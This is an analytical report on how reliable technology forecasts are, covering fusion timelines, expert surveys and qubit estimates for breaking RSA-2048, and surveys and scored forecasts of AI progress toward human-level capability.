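Fusion companies have a strong incentive to promise early dates because they use them to raise money. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) lists some of their earlier promises. Helion expected scientific break-even by 2017, Tri Alpha expected a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and in 2014 Lockheed expected a prototype within five years. None of these came true. Helion has since agreed to sell Microsoft 50 megawatts of power in 2028. *For a New Department of Energy lab to examine laser fusion* (2025) predicts that the private companies will almost certainly collapse, even though its author has never doubted that fusion is likely to succeed.

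Investors are now testing the claim that fusion only lacked funding. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) reports that fusion companies have raised $14.24 billion in six years. That is well below the cost of Logic III, about $38 billion in 2000 dollars, but the companies are starting with fifty more years of physics and better magnets and lasers. If most of them reach 2040 without selling any power, the claim will be much harder to defend.

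### When a quantum computer will break RSA-2048

RSA is a widely used encryption system that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. In the common version, RSA-2048, the number is 2,048 binary digits long, or 617 decimal digits. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could find the factors efficiently. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so prone to error that engineers must combine many physical qubits to make one reliable "logical" qubit.

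Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ have surveyed specialists for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, since 2019. They ask how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. Their question is much better than most in the older collections because they specify a task and a time limit and ask for probabilities.

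Specialists largely agree that large quantum computers will eventually work. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, found no known fundamental barrier to building them and advised security managers to ask "when" rather than "if". A few dissenters, such as the mathematician Gil Kalai, argue that noise will always prevent them from working.

Respondents choose a range for each period, such as "less than 5%", instead of an exact number. Mosca and Piani average the lower ends of the ranges to get a pessimistic figure and the upper ends to get an optimistic one, where "optimistic" means that the computer comes sooner. In the newest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (March 2026), the answers of 26 experts from universities and industry averaged a 28–49% chance within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. Individual experts' estimates vary much more widely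 than these averages. According to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, half the respondents put the ten-year chance at about 50% or more.

When it published the first edition in 2019, the Global Risk Institute acknowledged that experts still did not know when such a computer would arrive. The newest ten-year figure is the highest of the seven editions, so the experts as a group are more confident than they were in 2019. Their long-range forecasts cannot be checked yet. Only the five-year periods of the earliest editions have ended, and nobody has built the machine.

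The ten-year probability can rise even if the experts have not changed their minds. The ten-year period ended in 2033 in the 2023 survey and in 2034 in the 2024 survey, so an expert with a fixed view of the date would give a higher answer each year. In the newest survey, the probability is 21 to 23 points higher for fifteen years than for ten, which suggests that each extra year adds between four and five points.

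Mosca and Piani report in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* that the optimistic ten-year figure rose from 31% in 2023 to 34% in 2024. The passing of a year would raise the figure by at least that much, so the expected date had hardly moved. In the next edition the pessimistic figure rose from 19% to 28% and the optimistic one from 34% to 49%. Subtracting about four and a half points for the extra year leaves a real change of roughly five to ten points, equivalent to bringing the date forward by one or two years. The number of experts fell from 32 to 26 between these editions, so a change in who answered may explain some of the rise.

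Mosca and Piani also have a commercial interest. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ sells products that protect against quantum computers, and many respondents are building those computers. Both groups benefit if customers and investors expect the technology soon.

### The shrinking machine

While the experts' dates moved slowly, theorists sharply reduced their estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) cut the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. In February 2026 *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowered the number again with a more compact method of error correction, and in October Pappalardo's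 *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) proposed using cat qubits, which suppress one of the two main kinds of error. The newest estimates, from November, include those in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026).

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month |
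| The same, faster version | 400,000 | A day |
| Pappalardo, October 2026 | About 23,000 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days |
| The same, on cat qubits | 51,703 | 13.5 hours |

Counting only qubits exaggerates some of this progress. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for about five days is about 120 million. Much of the twentyfold saving in 2025 therefore came from letting a smaller machine run for longer. *The Pinnacle Architecture* improved more by this measure, since its one-day version needs fewer than 10 million qubit-hours.

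Most of these machines would also be too slow to count in the survey, which sets a limit of 24 hours. Among the estimates that meet the limit, the requirement has fallen from 20 million qubits to 400,000, or to about 52,000 if cat qubits work as hoped. But an attacker who wants a single valuable secret might be willing to wait a month, so a dangerous machine could exist before one that meets the survey's limit. Shaw argues in *Q-Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface* that RSA-2048 is the wrong benchmark, because elliptic-curve encryption, which is also widely used, will be broken sooner. Pappalardo's estimates support this argument, since breaking the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin would take at most 30,000 cat qubits and one hour.

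All these figures are calculated for machines that nobody has built. Pappalardo assumes that cat qubits never suffer the kind of error they are designed to suppress. With less perfect qubits, the estimate roughly doubles to 45,000.

The experts' dates moved in the same direction as the estimates. The summary on quantum.security links the jump in the newest survey to Gidney's result and to progress in error correction. But the dates moved little compared with the fall in the number of qubits required. If the size of quantum computers doubled every two years, a twentyfold cut in the requirement would save more than four doublings, or nearly nine years, while the experts' dates moved by one or two. Perhaps the experts had already expected theorists to find savings, or perhaps they think that making reliable qubits is a bigger obstacle than making many of them. The survey results are consistent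 with either explanation. Most of the experts had also probably answered before the 2026 results came out.

Further reductions may follow quickly. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a system using AI language models that redesigned the whole calculation. The redesign cut the number of Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive logical steps, from 2.7 billion in the 2019 design to under a billion.

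### How to act on an uncertain date

A security manager can often decide what to do without knowing the date. Mosca proposed a simple test, which a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's forum, *The Global Risk Intitute published Quantum Threat Time Report 2024* (2024), sets out. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to change to encryption that resists quantum computers, and *z* the number of years until somebody has a quantum computer that can break the old kind. There is a problem if

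*x* + *y* > *z*

The reason is that an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them. An organisation that starts changing its systems now will send its last message under the old encryption in year *y*, and that message must stay secret until year *x* + *y*.

A hospital might need to keep its records secret for 20 years and take 5 years to change its systems. If the computer is 15 years away, the hospital should have started 10 years ago, because 20 + 5 = 25, which is 10 more than 15. Even if it could change everything tonight, records copied today would be readable for the last 5 years of their required secrecy. A shop that needs to protect card payments for 1 year and also takes 5 years to change could wait 9 years before starting, because 1 + 5 = 6, which is 9 less than 15.

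Nobody knows *z*, but a company can use the survey's probabilities instead. A company with *x* = 4 and *y* = 6 that starts now is safe if the computer takes at least ten years to arrive. In the newest survey, the chance of an earlier arrival is 28–49%. If the company waits five years before starting, the computer must take at least fifteen years, and the risk rises to 51–70%. Waiting therefore adds 23 percentage points of risk under the survey's lower estimates and 21 under its higher ones. If exposure would cost the company $50 million, the delay adds between $10.5 million and $11.5 million to its expected loss, and it should start now unless waiting would save more than that. The decision is almost the same under either set of estimates, even though they differ widely on the chance that the computer arrives in time to do harm.

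An electricity company that wants to replace a coal plant with fusion has the opposite problem, because it suffers if the technology is late. The fact that 71% of fusion companies expect commercial power by the 2030s does not mean there is a 71% chance of it. Fusion has missed its predicted dates so often that the company would need another source of power ready for 2040, even if its engineers were certain that fusion would eventually work.

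## Surveys of AI researchers on when machines will match people

Like the fusion and quantum specialists, most AI researchers expect their technology to arrive, but few agree on when. Surveys of AI researchers are much larger, and their organizers have deliberately varied the wording, which shows how much the predicted date depends on how the question is asked.

In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues in Britain and America. Nearly all thought that a computer with the intelligence of an adult was at least twenty years away, and many chose more than fifty. Another poll was taken in 2006 at a Dartmouth College meeting marking fifty years since the workshop that gave AI its name. In that poll, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. The philosophers Vincent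 Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got earlier dates. Their median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. These polls asked different questions of different kinds of people, so they can't show whether opinion in the field had changed.

### Three surveys by the same team

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led three very similar surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025) covers the surveys of 2022 and 2023.

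All three surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the later surveys, Grace's team told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This definition is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, which required only a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person and which ought to be met sooner.

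Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The team fits a gamma curve to them and takes the linear pool of everyone's curves. In its simplest form the gamma curve is

F(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*θ*)

where *t* is the number of years from now and a larger *θ* means a longer wait. Suppose one researcher answers 2, 14 and 46 years, which fits *θ* = 20, and another answers 21, 139 and 461 years, which fits *θ* = 200. The average of their curves reaches 50% after 36 years, when the first researcher is 84% sure that HLMI has arrived and the second gives it 16%. The midpoint of their two 50% dates would be 76 years. As with the battery airliner, the pool leans towards people who strongly expect an early date. In 2023 the team entered "never" as 100 million years, so people who rule HLMI out hold the average curve down for as long as anyone could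 care about.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 mostly because time had passed. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, but this does not explain the shift, because those from the original two gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest. The confidence band around the average also narrowed in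 2023, but Grace and colleagues point out that this came from the larger sample, not from closer agreement among the researchers.

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by a date that has now passed. HLMI has not arrived, but this is only slight evidence against their forecast, which implied a 90% chance that it wouldn't arrive by then.

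Non-response could have biased the results. In 2023, industry researchers' share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to take part. This may not have changed the predicted dates much, because citation counts and time in the field had no significant effect on them. A survey of only the most eminent researchers would probably have produced similar dates.

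Where respondents had studied made a larger difference. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asian universities expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with North American degrees expected it in 74. In 2023, Asian-educated respondents still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Nobody has a good reason to think either group knows more about the future of AI, yet a different mix of countries would have changed the headline date.

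In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. A planner who quotes its 2047 estimate today is therefore quoting what researchers thought in October 2023, before three years of rapid progress.

### Every task by 2047 but every job by 2116

Some respondents answered a question about jobs instead of tasks. They estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do any occupation's work better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents gave even odds of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI.

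Respondents in all three surveys put full automation at least 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is very odd. If machines can do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than the surgeon, they can presumably do the job. HLMI also includes tasks that nobody does for a living, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they note that the questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the later date for jobs might include the chance of a war or another disaster. That chance would have to be very large to explain the gap. Suppose respondents gave HLMI an 85% chance by 2116 if science continues, and thought a disaster would prevent it altogether. They would have to put the probability of such a disaster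 at 41% to bring the overall chance down to 50%, because 0.59 × 0.85 is about 0.5.

The question about jobs also came at the end of a series. Respondents first gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers, 91, named computing and mathematical jobs, the category closest to their own work. Respondents who had just pictured the most difficult job to automate may well have given later dates than those asked about HLMI, who were asked about "every task" without being prompted to think about the hardest cases.

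Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggest two more possible explanations, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The second mistake is easy to make. Even Sarma and colleagues, who review such forecasts professionally, describe the full automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the wording of the question rules this out.

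In a third approach, the team asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the gap to human-level performance had closed in that time, rather than asking for a date. If a quarter of the gap had closed in five years, closing the whole gap would take twenty years at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation, though human-level performance in one area of AI is far from human-level performance at everything.

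### Asking for years or for probabilities

The team also randomly split respondents between two question formats. Half gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90% ("fixed probabilities"). The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years ("fixed years"). Both formats give three points on the same curve, so someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance within 20 years should write "20 years" next to 50% on one form and "50%" next to 20 years on the other.

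In 2023, respondents asked to name years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference was not an accident of one sample. After the first survey, Grace and colleagues noted that earlier forecasting research had found such differences but gave no clear guidance on which form of question is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. Using either form alone would have changed the 2023 headline date from 2047 to 2040 or 2057.

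The form of the question probably affects how easily people can express doubt. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of existing puts some pressure on respondents to accept that it will arrive, while someone asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years can answer 30%. Respondents may also take the choice of 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about what time scale is reasonable.

The fixed-years form is another problem for the date of 2116. Its questions about jobs stopped at 50 years, so these respondents gave no opinion about anything after 2073. For later years, the shape of the gamma curve determines their contribution to the average.

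### Different questions or no settled belief

On an optimistic reading, the different answers about tasks and jobs reflect different parts of researchers' definite beliefs. This is possible because respondents may have understood the words differently. The same reading can't explain the gap between 17 and 34 years, because both forms of the question were about the same event and random assignment made the two groups alike.

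At the other extreme, respondents might have no belief about the date and make up a number when asked. Some evidence supports this. The 2023 questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought a great deal about when something like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Grace and colleagues say that if small changes in wording produce large changes in the answers, even the averages may not be an accurate guide.

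But made-up numbers would not produce the same patterns in survey after survey. The answers also changed with events. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from the 2022 survey, so the predicted dates moved closer.

The results fit best with a belief that is real but vague. A researcher who thinks that HLMI is "a few decades off" can honestly write 17 years or 34, depending on how the question is framed. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift that made the news. If beliefs are this vague, a change between surveys with the same wording is informative, but the date itself could easily be off by more than a decade because of how the team asked the question.

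### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in the results are less likely to come from changes in who answered.

LEAP's experts are much more varied than Grace's conference authors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so at most 43% of these 277 experts are practitioners. The panel also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, whose answers the institute reports separately.

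In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the definition required a commercially available system that could

- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job
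- do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

This is an easier target than HLMI, which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. However, respondents forecast when LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed, rather than when it would exist. They gave the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100, and the year in which this would happen if it did.

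The median expert gave an 80% probability. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 is easy to misread as the year of even odds, but it assumes that the panel will agree at some point before 2100. To remove that assumption, multiply by 0.8:

P(agreed by year *t*) = 0.8 × P(agreed by year *t*, if agreed before 2100)

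Multiplying the conditional chances by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Since 50% is halfway between 40% and 60%, the overall chance reaches 50% roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, around 2057.

Even this is an approximation, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Suppose three panelists put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 60%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 30%, 90% and 50%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the panelists' own answers multiply to 30%, 72% and 30%, with a median of 30%. The LEAP figures rise by about 1.3 points a year between 2050 and 2065, so a ten-point error would move the date when the chance reaches 50% by seven or eight years. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking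 the median.

As in Grace's surveys, individual forecasts vary widely around the medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the early waves, attributes about half of the variation across all the questions to the uncertainty each expert states and about half to differences between experts. A planner who relied on one expert's range would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty.

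In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, LEAP asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of the 264 stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

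### When the panel judges its own forecasts

LEAP uses a panel vote because nobody can easily measure whether a system outperforms professionals in every desk job. A vote gives the question a definite resolution, but it means panelists have to predict how the panel will vote, perhaps decades from now, when most of its present members will have left. If the members are slow to admit that a machine has matched them, AGI will exist for years before they vote that it does, and 2050 will be too late a date for the technology. If they get carried away by an impressive product, the vote could come too early.

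The 2022 tournament's question about AGI depended on the judgment of one person, Nick Bostrom. Superforecasters put the chance that he would affirm AGI's existence at about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The LEAP answers imply about 40% by 2047. Superforecasters probably do expect AGI sooner than they did, but part of the difference may reflect how easily they think Bostrom and the panel can be persuaded.

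An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the panel, objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability.

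The commenter was right, because two experts with very different views of the future should both answer 23%. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and so see no chance of a majority for it. The other might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. The institute rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

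*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that even the "slow" scenario was demanding. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, whereas the median forecast for a reliable household robot on the forecasting site Metaculus was mid-2032. Experts who expected less progress than the scenario described still had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. The answers can show that experts considered rapid progress less likely than the alternatives, but not that everyone who chose "slow" expected such robots.

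The AGI question of 2026 asks how likely a majority vote is, so the 80% is the probability of that majority rather than the share of people voting for it.

### What is stable and what is not

The surveys agree much better on whether human-level AI will come than on when. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that it will arrive this century, even with the extra requirement that a panel must agree, and the superforecasters of 2022 were not far below. This agreement is fairly recent, since 41% of those polled at Dartmouth in 2006 answered "never". Grace's surveys are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because they asked only when HLMI would be feasible, and the gamma curves fitted to the answers leave little room for the possibility that it never will be.

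Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

The predicted date depends heavily on who answers. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI likens them to junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common among people concerned with AI safety. Both they and the conference authors in 2023 gave dates for HLMI, but the forecasters' median was 17 years earlier.

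Opinion may have moved again since the latest surveys. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people, could arrive as early as 2027. Experts who make headlines by changing their minds are not a random sample, so their views do not show what the typical researcher now thinks. A planner also cannot update the 2023 date by extending its trend, because the date moved by one year in the six years before 2022 and by thirteen years in the year after.

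## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, though it is too early to check the surveys' dates for human-level AI. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also predicted when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, and other groups have since forecast test scores, company revenues and competition results a few months or years ahead.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

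The tasks ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Grace's team asked how many years it would be before each one had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) checked the answers in February 2023, six and a half years later. To allow the laboratories a year to do the work, Levermore used the chances that the median answers implied for five and a half years after the survey. These chances added up to an expected total of about nine tasks. He judged that AI had publicly done ten, with a plausible range of 7 to 15 because some verdicts were debatable.

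The first version of the analysis gave the respondents a Brier score of 0.19. Levermore raised it to 0.21 after changing his mind about two tasks, beating the best players of the video game StarCraft and explaining a computer's moves in a game. Both scores are better than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would earn. Levermore also tried multiplying and dividing every predicted wait by 1.5. Both changes worsened the score, to about 0.26 and 0.29, so the respondents had the overall pace about right.

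The experts were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who expected nine of the 32, with no idea which, would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, practically the same as the experts. The experts did know something about the order, because shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks worsens the score to about 0.27 on average. Levermore's shuffled score of 0.31 suggests that they knew more, but he tried only one shuffle. Their confident mistakes worsened their score about as much as their knowledge of the order improved it.

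About 70% of the penalty came from six tasks that AI had done even though Levermore's method gave them only a 10% chance. They included writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. AI had improved faster at text and code than the respondents expected. Levermore thought his method was unfair to them because it rounds each chance down to the nearest figure they gave, but drawing straight lines between those figures gives much the same score. Progress in robotics and games was slower than they expected. They gave at least even odds to four tasks that AI had not done: folding laundry as well as people do, winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, and winning half of a set of Atari games after twenty minutes' practice.

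Grace's team repeated the questions in 2022, and the new answers make the earlier success look partly lucky. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 2016 dates and found six too early and six too late. The 2022 dates were much worse. Respondents thought AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten champion poker players in 2019. They put five other tasks between four and ten years away, but ChatGPT did all five about three months after the survey closed.

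Alexander suspects that people predict AI will manage a moderately difficult task in about the same number of years, no matter when they are asked. Someone who always answers "six years" will be right only if asked six years before the event. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, half as far as it would have if people had kept giving the same number of years.

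Apparently no one published a full rescoring at the ten-year mark in 2026. The 2016 respondents had given AI at least even odds of achieving 28 of the 32 tasks by then. One of the other four was proving new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, which they gave a 10% chance by 2026 and even odds only by 2066. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples. The median date was therefore about forty years too late, though the respondents had not ruled out 2026.

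### Steinhardt's contest and the MATH test

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a contest to predict the best score AI would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per test. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. The other two tested recognising actions in videos and classifying images altered to fool the system.

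| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) found that the results for MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions, so the forecasters had been overconfident as well as too low. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which partly explains the overconfidence. However, Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which worked without that limit. AI's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

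The size of the MATH miss was also partly due to luck. One system, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers released the result on the day the forecasts fell due. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high. A record that stays flat for months and then jumps is hard to forecast for a particular date, even for someone who has the general pace right.

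Steinhardt thought the typical AI researcher would have done even worse. He had been surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected more than 50% accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. This is only his impression, because researchers had not registered forecasts that he could score.

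Steinhardt registered his own forecasts the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that accuracy on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The pooled Metaculus forecast did slightly better than his, while Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result. He became more hopeful that experts can forecast well if they have to write down probabilities and have some reason to get them right, because the bad expert forecasts he remembered came from hallway conversations.

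### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts with superforecasters. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters worked through four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions in 2025, the four AI results below had surprised both groups. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

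| AI result | Chance given by specialists | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but the specialists came closer on all of these questions. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The specialists had expected 600,000 tonnes and the superforecasters 320,000.

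Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their advantage on AI may have come partly from general optimism about technology rather than greater knowledge. Over all 38 questions, specialists forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

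Pooling forecasts helped across the tournament as a whole, but it could not correct the AI forecasts because both groups erred in the same direction. Averaging their probabilities of an olympiad gold gives about 5%, which is less accurate than the specialists' own forecast.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters with unusually early dates for human-level AI were better at predicting AI test scores. In a survey around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of the year from 421 people, mostly followers of the site. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results.

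| Measure | Best at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
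| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The test forecasts were about right overall, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. Many respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the test, 70–87% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

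The revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, the OpenAI part of which dated from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, so their forecasts would still have been far too low.

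The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers of its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But there were only three questions, and the outcome depended on how OpenAI chose to rate its own models.

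*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, overestimated how fast AI would progress. The AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. Counting every prediction equally would raise the 65% to 75%, because nearly half of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

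### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a wider mix of members, and its short-range forecasts were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a November and December 2025 round in which experts forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 figure about five years early.

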